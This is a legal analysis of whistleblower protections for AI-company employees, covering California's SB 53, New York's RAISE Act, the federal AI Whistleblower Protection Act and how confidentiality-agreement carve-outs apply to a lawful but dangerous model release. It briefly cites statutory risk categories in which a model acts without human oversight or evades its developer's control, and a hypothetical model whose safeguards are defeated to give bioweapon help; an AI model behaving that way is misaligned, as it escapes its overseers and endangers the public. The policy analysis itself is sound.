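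A more serious uncertainty is whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress, which LawAI and Luskin both doubted. The contractor laws and New York's section 740 name Congress expressly, so a company could argue that California's legislature left it out on purpose. An employee who wants to be safe can report to the state attorney general, who may forward her report to the federal government. Before doing so, the attorney general must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The act also exempts these reports from public records requests, which should reassure companies about their secrets. But LawAI criticized the act for not expressly guaranteeing that the employee can remain anonymous or that officials will keep her identity confidential.

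The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, is not on the list. A covered employee who wants to report a lawful danger must therefore go to the attorney general. LawAI said the attorney general's office has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and urged the two agencies to work together and build the expertise to judge such reports.

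### A danger that counts as a catastrophic risk

One of the two ways a covered employee can use section 1107.1 is to report a catastrophic danger, which need not involve any violation. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. The quoted phrase uses the same words as the federal test in a different order, so a court might look to the factors from Chambers's case to interpret it.

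Catastrophic risk has a demanding definition, which FindLaw also reproduces. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
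- It acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A model's output does not count if similar information is already publicly available from another source. Lost share value does not count as property damage.

LawAI objected that the 50-person threshold seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, whereas New York's law can protect a warning about serious harm to one person. It also feared that potential whistleblowers would stay silent because nobody can calculate the harm from a new technology precisely. Luskin wrote that employees would have to show more than a good-faith concern, "departing from standard whistleblower law." But "reasonable cause to believe" is the standard section 1102.5 already uses, and LawAI considered it friendly to whistleblowers.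 An employee does not have to prove how many people would die, and if she has good evidence that a model can help someone make a contagious weapon, the threshold is unlikely to be her main obstacle to protection.

The threshold is a more serious obstacle for smaller or more gradual harms. LawAI gave the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times, so that no single incident is large enough. A medical chatbot that gave many patients slightly wrong doses might fit that description. An employee who sees the first signs of such harm has less protection from her confidentiality agreement than one who fears a catastrophe. The legislature deliberately aimed the act at disasters, and a company can correct a faulty chatbot after the first reports of harm, but neither fact justifies the difference.

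The limits on how the harm must occur also exclude some disasters. An employee's warning may qualify if a model plans and carries out an attack on a power grid by itself, but it does not qualify under the cyberattack category if the model enables a human hacker to do the same damage, however many people might die. LawAI criticized this gap, which is hard to justify because an employee may see equally alarming test results in both cases.

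SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from catastrophic risk. Luskin compared such activity to nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health. An employee who fears a lawful military use of her company's model therefore cannot report it under SB 53 as a catastrophic risk. The federal laws for contractors have no such exclusion, so they might protect her unless her report concerns an intelligence agency. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, which could matter for classified work.

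### Turning safety promises into legal duties

Section 1107.1 also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53's own safety and transparency rules. These rules make some previously lawful conduct reportable. They apply to all frontier developers to some degree, but most heavily to large ones, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from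 its models. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release, and managers skip the tests to meet a launch date. Employees who complained about OpenAI's rushed tests in 2024 had no rule to cite, but since January 2026 skipping a promised test has violated California law, with a penalty of up to $1 million. An employee can report the violation without showing that anyone was likely to die.

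More people can report such a violation than can report a lawful danger. SB 53 confirms that employees outside its definition of "covered employee" can still report breaches of the act under section 1102.5. The federal trade secret immunity also applies, as do the many carve-outs that permit reports of violations to government agencies. An ordinary carve-out written years before SB 53 may therefore cover a report about a skipped safety test.

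This protection is only as strong as the framework, which the developer writes itself. A promise to test for biological risks "where appropriate" would be much harder to break than a promise to test every model. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Some developers may respond to the law by promising less. The act limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to cover ten subjects, including the use of outside testers and the security of model weights. But the developer has to describe its approach to each subject, not meet a minimum level of safety.

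The two ways of reporting differ most when a company discloses that its model is dangerous. If the company follows its framework, publishes the alarming test results and releases the model anyway, it may not have violated SB 53. Only covered employees could then rely on section 1107.1 to report the release, and only if the danger counts as a catastrophic risk.

### Uncertainty about companies and covered employees

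A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In late January 2026, LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That list is probably out of date, because developers tend to train each generation of models with more computing power while the threshold stays the same. Google and Anthropic both have far more than $500 million in revenue, so each becomes a large frontier developer once it begins training a model above the threshold. Companies often keep their computing figures secret, so an employee may not know whether the law applies to her employer. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions.

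It is also unclear which employees are covered. LawAI thought a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because one type of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes harm. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or only part of it. The act directs courts to construe it liberally, which supports the broad reading, and LawAI thought most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. A salesperson who happens to see a frightening test result is almost certainly not covered.

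The list of critical safety incidents mainly determines whose job makes them a covered employee. It does not require an incident to have happened, and an employee responsible for preventing one is covered even if she succeeds. The definition therefore already meets part of Luskin's criticism, that harm should not have to occur before someone can blow the whistle. The stronger objection is that a narrow definition excludes people who know about a danger but are not responsible for it. LawAI saw one advantage in this limit, since people who assess these risks for a living are likely to make better-informed reports. That is a weak reason to let a company silence everyone else, though it does give officials reason to take those reports more seriously.

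SB 53 more clearly omits contractors. LawAI noted that some who work full time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are employees, and Greenberg Traurig warned developers about California's broad definitions of employment. An independent tester hired for a month would find it much harder to make that case. She would be better protected in New York, where section 740 covers individual contractors. SB 53 does not mention former employees either, so a researcher who signs a lawful agreement, resigns and later decides to report a danger cannot be sure that section 1107.1 still protects her.

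### Notice, anonymous reports and the cost of a violation

Developers must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. They can either post a permanent notice in the workplace and also give it to new hires and remote staff, or send every covered employee a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. The notice partly makes up for the lack of a prescribed carve-out, but an employee who receives it in January and rereads only her confidentiality agreement in November may still believe she has to stay silent. The notice may also help settle who is covered, because a company that sends it to someone every year would find it awkward to argue in court that she was never a covered employee.

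Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously within the company. They must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director the employee accuses.

LawAI found that the internal process and the protection from retaliation set different standards for an employee's belief. She may use the anonymous process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore follow the process correctly, lose her anonymity and have no protection under that section. A company may be able to work out who sent a report if only a few people had access to the facts, and LawAI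 noted that the act does not expressly forbid it to try.

The cost to a company of using a forbidden clause appears small. The $1 million penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish required documents, makes false statements, fails to report incidents or breaks its framework, but not when it violates section 1107.1. LawAI pointed to the Labor Code's general penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. It acknowledged that an employee's lawsuit could be a stronger deterrent. Luskin doubted this because the section does not expressly provide for back pay or for compensatory and punitive damages. LawAI and Greenberg Traurig both expected that an employee could recover damages.

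The procedural rules favor employees more than the penalties do. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. She can ask for a temporary court order by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

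Because a forbidden contract is itself a violation, a covered employee could arguably ask for such an order before she discloses anything. That would spare her the risk that Mary Cafasso took. But asking would identify her to her employer as someone who may have something to report, so few employees are likely to try it.

No lawsuit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by early December 2026, and courts have not resolved these uncertainties. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish annual figures on covered employees' reports in an anonymized report to the legislature and governor. Those figures should give the first indication of whether anyone is using the law.

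### New York's RAISE Act and its call for AI whistleblowers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures publicly and report safety incidents promptly from January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq. The state's attorney general will be able to sue companies that don't comply.

In September 2026 the attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who knew of "unsafe or illegal conduct" at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's website. Mondaq's account of her alert lists several laws she could enforce, including New York's data security law and the federal anti-hacking law. It advises companies to train managers not to retaliate and to review their internal reporting channels, but mentions no new requirement for confidentiality agreements in either the alert or the RAISE Act.

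The RAISE Act may still limit what those agreements can prevent. Once it is in force, an employee who believes her company hid a safety incident can report a suspected violation of law, which most carve-outs already permit. That does not help an employee whose company complies with the act but releases a dangerous model.

For her, the word "unsafe" in James's alert is more useful, because section 740 protects reports to a public body, such as the attorney general's office, about a substantial and specific danger. But the alert does not remove that section's requirement to notify the employer first, so an employee who goes straight to the attorney general's website could lose her protection from retaliation unless an exception applies, such as when the danger is imminent or her supervisor already knows and will not act.

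## Voiding a clause or banning it: evidence on deterrence and the federal AI bills

A legislature that wants to free workers from a gag clause can make the clause unenforceable, or it can ban employers from writing it and penalize those that do. The choice matters mainly because workers may not know what a court would enforce, so a void clause may still keep them quiet, as staff at Google DeepMind feared theirs would. The main AI whistleblower bill in Congress would protect some reports of lawful dangers, but it does not mention confidentiality agreements. How serious that omission is depends partly on how much void clauses deter people.

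### What agencies and specialists have seen

Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan asked GAO to examine how secrecy agreements affect disclosures to the government. Between June 2024 and March 2026, GAO interviewed officials at the SEC, OSHA, the Internal Revenue Service and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition. It also interviewed specialists from six organizations that help people make disclosures or advise employers. GAO used its judgment to choose both groups, and found some of the organizations through referrals.

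Most of the specialists thought that certain agreements discourage disclosures, including those that do not specify which reporting channels are permitted. Their view supports carve-outs that name agencies over vague exceptions for whatever the law allows. But specialists who help whistleblowers mostly meet people who are already considering a report, so they cannot count the people who read a contract and gave up. GAO did not estimate how many reports such agreements prevent. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, wrote that GAO had found that sweeping agreements chill reporting, but GAO reported only that experienced people believe they do.

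The FTC's evidence is more concrete because it comes from actual cases, although GAO did not report how many. FTC officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate with the agency, or had limited their cooperation, because of a secrecy agreement. Others answered questions only after notifying the company under investigation, which gave the company time to prepare its answers and shape testimony.

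The FTC has also tried something close to voiding. In June 2023 its competition bureau said in a memo that contract terms impeding its investigations are contrary to public policy and unenforceable. The agency made a similar statement about franchise agreements in July 2024. GAO did not list the FTC among the agencies that, like the SEC, take action against restrictive agreements. The officials' accounts suggest that an agency's declaration does not reach everyone who has signed such a clause. They do not prove that penalties work better, because GAO did not say whether the refusals came before or after the memo and had no comparable evidence from the SEC.

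Secrecy agreements are only one of several deterrents. Specialists told GAO that people fear dismissal and blacklisting across their field. Two mentioned the cost of hiring a lawyer to find out what an agreement allows. A clear carve-out could save a worker much of that cost, but it would do nothing about blacklisting, which is a particular worry in frontier AI because the field has so few large employers.

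### Studies of workers' beliefs and online reviews

Some economists have measured how workers respond to restrictive contracts, though not in AI safety. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) used a survey of more than 11,000 US workers to study noncompetes, which bar people from joining a competitor. Most workers with unenforceable noncompetes believed a court would enforce them. When the researchers told workers what the law was, many changed their beliefs, but they still considered unenforceable noncompetes when deciding whether to take a new job.

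The first result shows why voiding a clause without telling anyone may achieve little. The second suggests that even an accurate notice may not remove all of the clause's deterrent effect, perhaps because workers expect to be sued anyway or feel bound by their promise.

The effect may be much larger or smaller for safety reports. An employer can easily see that a former engineer has joined a rival, but a whistleblower may be able to report anonymously and so have less to fear from the contract. But an engineer who changes jobs usually gains something, such as higher pay, while a person who reports a danger often gains nothing for herself, so a smaller legal risk might be enough to stop her.

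*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examined laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that limited the use of secrecy agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. It found that workers shared more negative information on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, after the laws took effect.

This is better evidence that limits on secrecy agreements can change what people say. But a Glassdoor review is anonymous, takes a few minutes and usually concerns pay or managers. A report about an AI model's test results may contain facts that only a few people know, so anonymity protects its author much less. The state laws also concerned unlawful acts and came during the publicity around #MeToo, which may have encouraged people to speak regardless of their contracts. The study therefore can't be used to predict how many more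 engineers would report a lawful danger if Congress banned gag clauses.

Neither study compared different carve-outs. Researchers could test them directly by giving workers the same confidentiality agreement with different exceptions and asking which disclosures they think it allows. One version could use KBR's exception for possible violations of federal law, another could use BlueLinx's broader wording on communicating with agencies, and a third could expressly mention dangerous practices that are lawful. This would show whether workers understand the differences that lawyers argue about, but not how many would report.

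Together, the interviews and studies make it likely that void clauses silence some people, but they do not show how many. They also do not show that fining employers would produce more reports than sending every worker a clear notice.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced S. 1792 on May 15, 2025 with five other senators from both parties. In a June 2025 press release, his office said that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements had discouraged workers from approaching the government. That week, 22 groups wrote to the committee responsible for the bill, saying that insiders had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal."

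The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover lawful but dangerous AI practices in two ways. A worker could report an "AI security vulnerability," meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. Poor protection of a model's weights would probably qualify even if it broke no law. A worker could also report an "AI violation," which includes violations of federal law and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths.

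The phrase about a failure to respond is the weakest part of the definition. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argued that it would make a worker prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. An employer could then claim that almost any measure it had taken was an appropriate response. The authors, who work with two groups that support AI whistleblower protection, recommended deleting the phrase so that the bill would match the test for federal employees.

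They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation. She would need to show only that she had good reason to think the response was inadequate. But read literally, the bill might not protect the first person to notice a danger if she tells her manager the day she finds it. The company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there is no failure for her to report yet. That early conversation is also the one most likely to get the problem fixed quickly.

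Workers could report to the Attorney General, an "appropriate regulatory official," a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Naming Congress avoids the doubt that SB 53 leaves about whether "federal authority" includes it. Inside the company, a worker could tell a supervisor or someone she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. The list leaves out journalists and outside researchers. It might also leave out a government office that tests AI models but has no power to regulate them.

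The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes them as people who work or worked for AI companies. The bill's text is broader, because it defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work. A nurse who reported that her hospital was ignoring a dangerous diagnostic system could therefore be protected.

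### What a worker could recover

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Labor Department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to show that her report contributed to the employer's action. If she won, she would be entitled to reinstatement, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including her legal costs.

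In the text the U.S. Senate published, the bill adopts the aviation whistleblower law's procedure for the initial complaint, which gives a worker only 90 days to file, and sets no other deadline for that step. Legal 500 describes the bill as allowing six years to file a claim, but that period applies to the later lawsuit. A worker who relied on the six-year figure and waited a year might be too late to file the initial complaint.

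The bill offers no awards like the SEC's, and it does not mention shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. They think the bill would probably let a worker recover equity she had already earned, but they consider the law on unvested shares unsettled, so they want the back-pay provision to name equity. For an employee like Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, that wording could matter more than the doubling of lost salary.

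### Whether the anti-waiver clause reaches confidentiality agreements

Grassley's office justified the bill by pointing to secrecy agreements, but the bill's text never mentions them. The closest provision, section 3(c), prevents any contract, policy or condition of employment from waiving or altering the "rights and remedies provided for in this section." It expressly covers agreements that require arbitration or mediation before a worker can seek relief.

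On a narrow reading, section 3(c) has no effect on a confidentiality agreement. The section creates a right not to suffer retaliation. An employee who promises to keep test results secret has not given up that right, because she can still file a complaint if the company fires her for reporting them. Section 3(c) would therefore void a severance term that released her retaliation claim, but not her promise of secrecy.

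On a broader reading, the right is to report without being punished, so a contract that makes a worker pay damages for reporting alters it. A similar clause in Sarbanes-Oxley forbids only waiver, so the word "altered" in the bill should add something to that ban. The bill also forbids employers to "threaten" a worker over a protected report or discriminate against her in the terms of "post-employment." A letter demanding damages from a former employee could by itself violate that rule.

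Gitau and colleagues take the broader reading, that an employer could not enforce an agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. A court would probably agree, if necessary by treating the new law as a strong public policy against enforcement. But an employee deciding whether to call a senator should not have to predict how a court will interpret the word "altered." When Congress and federal agencies wanted to restrict the agreements themselves, as in the rule for government contractors, they named confidentiality agreements explicitly.

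The bill protects a worker only for a "lawful act" of disclosure, which could also help an employer. Suppose her report describes a danger that breaks no law and includes a trade secret, such as the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards. The federal trade secret immunity would not apply without a suspected violation, and S. 1792 does not extend it. The company could argue that disclosing the secret was unlawful, so the bill did not protect her at all. She could answer that Congress would be unlikely to authorize reports about AI dangers but exclude the technical evidence for them. A sentence extending the immunity to reports protected by the bill would resolve this dispute.

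Even on the broader reading, section 3(c) would help workers only after they had spoken. It does not require employers to remove a gag clause, add a carve-out or tell staff about their new rights. SB 53 at least requires a notice to covered employees. Under S. 1792, a company could keep issuing an agreement that banned every disclosure to the government, and most people who signed it would have no reason to know that Congress had changed its effect.

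### Where the federal proposals stand in December 2026

None of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure lets the Senate approve a bill quickly, but a single senator can stop it. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked several bills that way in their last week before the election campaign. Grassley's attempt evidently failed, since Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on November 5. The failure is weak evidence of how much support the bill has. But this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and a bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

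Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote, since Congress passes a defense bill every year. They praised the amendment for covering contractors, although S. 1792 already does. They also pointed out that neither version would penalize an employer for writing a gag clause.

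It is unclear whether lawmakers will accept an amendment to the defense bill. On December 3, they were still considering what to include, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

The Great American AI Act has changed more. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had helped request the GAO review, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. That draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues criticized its whistleblower protections, along with those in the other proposals, for helping workers only after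 they had spoken up.

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors divided it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven of the resulting bills had passed the House Science Committee but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no later step. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the bill in November and said a combined package could be ready for a vote in December.

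It is unclear whether the draft's whistleblower protections survived its division. The announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, but not employee protections. Obernolte also cosponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, so he may have expected that bill to cover whistleblower protections.

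The omission would matter because the sponsors want one national standard. Trahan's office told Saxena that the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress displaced all of SB 53 without replacing section 1107.1, covered employees would lose their clearest right to report a catastrophic danger even when no law has been broken. If it displaced only the law's safety rules, they could still report such a danger but could no longer cite a breach of those rules.

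Like SB 53, a federal safety law would create new violations, such as skipping an audit, that existing carve-outs let employees report. A developer could still complete its audits, disclose alarming results and release the model without committing any violation for employees to report, which is the problem S. 1792 tries to solve.

### The case for penalizing the clause

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a ban modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. It would bar employers from imposing, maintaining, enforcing or threatening to enforce any confidentiality or nondisparagement agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" a protected report. Gitau and colleagues argue that the current bill helps workers who know their rights and will risk a dispute, while a larger group stays silent because they think their contracts bind them. They don't measure that group, but their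 description of how people react is consistent with the research on noncompetes.

The best reason for a ban is that an employer faces no penalty when a clause is merely voided, so it can keep doubtful wording in its forms for as long as the wording deters people. A penalty gives the employer a reason to remove it. The SEC's cases show that penalties can at least change the wording of agreements, because several companies rewrote their forms and law firms advised other clients to check theirs.

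A ban would also let the government act before anyone has reported a danger, whereas a retaliation law applies only after someone has reported one and suffered for it. Under a ban, a worker could send the agency the contract without revealing any secrets about a model, and the agency could order the company to change it for everyone. This would be much less risky for her than disclosing test results, though a company that forbids staff to reveal the agreement's terms may discourage even that.

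### Drafting traps

Employers would find the proposed wording difficult to apply, because whether a clause "could reasonably be understood" to restrict a report depends on how a judge thinks a worker would read it. Health Net and Foot Locker had good carve-outs in their agreements but still paid penalties under the SEC's rule because of another sentence.

The trap would catch far more employers under S. 1792, because its definition of an employer extends beyond AI companies. A furniture store that uses a chatbot might violate the ban with an old confidentiality form that doesn't mention AI. Rule 21F-17 also applies to everyone, but few furniture stores have staff who know about securities fraud.

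Congress could avoid most of this by limiting the ban to companies that develop advanced models and by including in the statute a short carve-out that employers could safely copy. The carve-out would need to cover reports of danger as well as violations, name the permitted recipients, and override any conflicting term. Congress could also give employers a few months to correct old agreements before penalties began. Copying the carve-out would be easier than studying settlements, and workers who change jobs would come to recognize it.

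Gitau and colleagues do not specify where in the bill their ban on gag clauses would go, a gap that Congress would also need to fix. The civil penalty they propose applies to anyone who violates subsection (a) of section 3, which prohibits retaliation, and the bill's complaint procedure also depends on a violation of that subsection. If Congress put the ban in a new subsection, neither the penalty nor the complaint procedure would cover violations of it.

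### Penalties without proof of harm

A ban would punish companies for wording that may never have silenced anyone, as the SEC's rule already does. But requiring proof of harm would let companies escape punishment for the clauses that were most effective at silencing people, because those people do not contact the agency.

That justifies a penalty without proof of harm, but not a very large one. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum of 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which is $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. If each signed agreement counted as a violation, the maximum penalty for 100 agreements would equal the company's annual revenue. The 1 percent maximum makes more sense for a deliberate campaign of retaliation than for an outdated template.

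At the other extreme, Foot Locker's rate of about $1,000 per agreement would hardly affect a large AI developer. Congress could set a modest penalty for failing to correct a form agreement and reserve larger ones for companies that threaten someone or keep a clause after a warning. It could also let workers claim a payment, like Washington State's $10,000, without waiting for an agency to act.

### Leaks of secrets

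Employers may also fear that a ban would expose their secrets. That risk depends mainly on who may receive a report. If the law banned only contracts that obstruct reports to officials, a company could still forbid leaks to the press, competitors and foreign governments. A carve-out could also exclude model weights unless an official asked for them.

S. 1792 gives companies some reason for concern even without a ban. The trade secret immunity requires a worker to disclose in confidence, but the bill has no such condition and does not require the official who receives a secret to protect it. The bill also permits reports to any member of Congress, and some members' offices may have no secure way to store a method for defeating a model's safeguards. SB 53 addresses part of this problem with rules on how the state attorney general handles reports.

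The objection becomes much stronger if Congress also accepts the reformers' proposal on public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect a worker who goes public after official channels fail, when she reasonably believes they would be futile, or when she reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious. With the ban also in place, a company that forbade staff to give confidential information to journalists would have to include an exception for emergencies, and an employee would have to judge whether one had arrived. If she was right, her warning might save lives, but if it included the dangerous prompts, nobody could make them secret again. A law could reduce that risk by letting her tell the public that the danger exists and what kind of danger it is, while allowing her to give the technical details only to officials.

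## A standard carve-out applied to a lawful but dangerous AI release

Unless Congress passes a law like S. 1792, an employee who wants to report a lawful danger must rely on her contract's carve-out and on the statutes already in force. How much these protect her depends on whom she tells and on a few words in the carve-out. The text below is a composite of common forms, not any company's actual clause.

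> Nothing in this agreement prevents you from reporting possible violations of law to any government agency charged with enforcing any law, from assisting that agency's investigations, or from making other disclosures protected by law. You do not need the company's permission and do not have to notify it. You may keep any award an agency pays you. You will not be liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or for including one in a court document filed under seal. You may discuss your pay and working conditions with anyone. You may discuss or disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment, discrimination or any other conduct you have reason to believe is unlawful.

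The first sentence adapts the carve-out that KBR adopted in 2015, as reprinted in Mondaq's *US Securities and Exchange Commission announces first whistleblower protection case*. The phrase about enforcement resembles one in a sample clause that the lawyer London offered employers in *The SEC is Serious about the Whistleblower Protection Rule. Don't Blow It!* The last sentence follows the statement that California prescribes, as printed by the legal research site Counsel Stack. The rest of the agreement forbids the employee to disclose any nonpublic information about the company's business.

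### Six people she might tell

A large AI developer in California tests a new model and finds that, once someone gets past the safeguards, the model gives expert help in making a biological weapon that could kill hundreds of people. Managers discuss the results and release the model. The company's published safety framework requires the tests and the discussion, but does not commit the company to withholding a model with bad results. SB 53 requires a summary of the results at release, and the company publishes an accurate one without the technical details. The act allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets or public safety, according to the text AGORA publishes. The company has also told its investors the truth, so it has broken no law and no published commitment.

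An employee who ran the tests thinks outsiders need the details missing from the published summary to understand how easily the safeguards failed. She can repeat the summary to anyone because it is no longer secret. The table covers the unpublished details, and its last column assumes that some of them are trade secrets.

| Recipient | Do the contract's words permit it? | Does a statute override the contract? | Does trade secret liability remain? |
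|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Yes, but only through "protected by law" | Yes, SB 53 (untested) | Possibly (untested) |
| Member of Congress | Only if SB 53 protects the report | Doubtful (untested) | Probably |
| Federal testing body with no enforcement powers | Only if SB 53 protects the report | Probably, SB 53 (untested) | Possibly (untested) |
| Her own lawyer | Probably, while she suspects a violation | No statute clearly does | Not while she suspects a violation |
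| Outside researcher | No | No | Yes |
| Journalist | No | No | Yes |

The attorney general enforces the law, but the employee has no possible violation to report. The words "other disclosures protected by law" permit her report because section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, added by SB 53, protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. That section would prevent the company from enforcing the agreement even if it had no carve-out.

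Trade secret liability is less certain. The federal immunity requires a suspected violation, and section 1107.1 restricts contracts and retaliation without mentioning trade secret lawsuits. The employee's best argument is that section 1107.1 borrows much of its language from section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, but omits that section's express exception for policies that protect trade secrets (see FindLaw's copy). Under SB 53, the attorney general must also consider risks to trade secrets before passing on a covered employee's report, which suggests that the legislature expected such reports to contain them. The company could cite a different provision, under which the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law," which include trade secret claims. The employee's argument seems stronger, but she would be safer describing the test results and leaving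 out the prompts that defeated the safeguards.

Whether SB 53 covers a disclosure to Congress or the testing body depends on what the act means by "a federal authority." The company could argue that an authority must have power over someone, since the act uses the broader phrase "federal government entity" elsewhere. But the act also refers to "an authority, including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency," which implies that other kinds of body can be authorities, and it directs courts to interpret it liberally. The testing body has a better claim to be an authority than a single member of Congress, because it is a federal agency with responsibility for the subject.

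The composite carve-out mentions lawyers only in its immunity notice, so once an employee's lawyer tells her the release is legal, nothing in the carve-out clearly allows her to keep sharing the details.

This matters if she wants the lawyer to send an anonymous report. The trade secret immunity in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Exceptions to prohibitions* covers disclosures to an official "either directly or indirectly." Section 1107.1 has no such phrase and does not list lawyers. A court would probably treat the lawyer as her messenger to the attorney general, though none has ruled on this. She can reduce the risk by first showing the lawyer only her contract and the published summary.

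The sentence on unlawful acts allows disclosure to anyone, including a researcher or a journalist, but it does not apply to a lawful release. The sentence on working conditions would let the employee tell a journalist that she had too little time for the tests, but not what the tests found.

### If the framework had promised not to release the model

If the framework had ruled out releasing a model with these results, the release would be a possible violation of SB 53, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The contract would then clearly permit a report to the attorney general, two California statutes would protect the report, and the trade secret immunity would apply.

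Most of the other answers would change too. The immunity covers disclosures to any government official, so the employee could give the details in confidence to the testing body or the member of Congress without trade secret liability. The carve-out's first words mention only enforcement agencies, but a disclosure that qualifies for immunity is arguably "protected by law."

Even the journalist's row would change. The composite lets the employee disclose unlawful acts in the workplace to anyone, and it has no exception for trade secrets. California would allow the company to add one, but the prescribed statement doesn't include it. The company could argue that releasing a product is not an act "in the workplace," though the state senators who gave a restaurant's spoiled meat as an example of an unlawful act evidently read the phrase more broadly. The employee could therefore, without breaching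 the contract, tell a reporter that the company had broken its promise, but she could still be liable for handing over trade secrets.

Managers could avoid the violation by changing the framework before the release. The act gives them 30 days to publish a material change, so in the meantime an employee might see only the old promise on the company's website. If she reported a breach during that time, she would be mistaken, but her belief would be reasonable, so she should keep her protection.

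### If the company had misled investors

If the company had told investors that the model passed its tests, both Rule 21F-17 and the composite carve-out would let the employee report possible fraud to the SEC and keep any award.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements made in private, so a false claim in a private investor presentation may violate SB 53 as well as securities law. She could also report the lie to the attorney general, without showing that the risk mattered to the company's value. The test results would be the main evidence of the lie, so the immunity should cover them if she disclosed them in confidence to report it.

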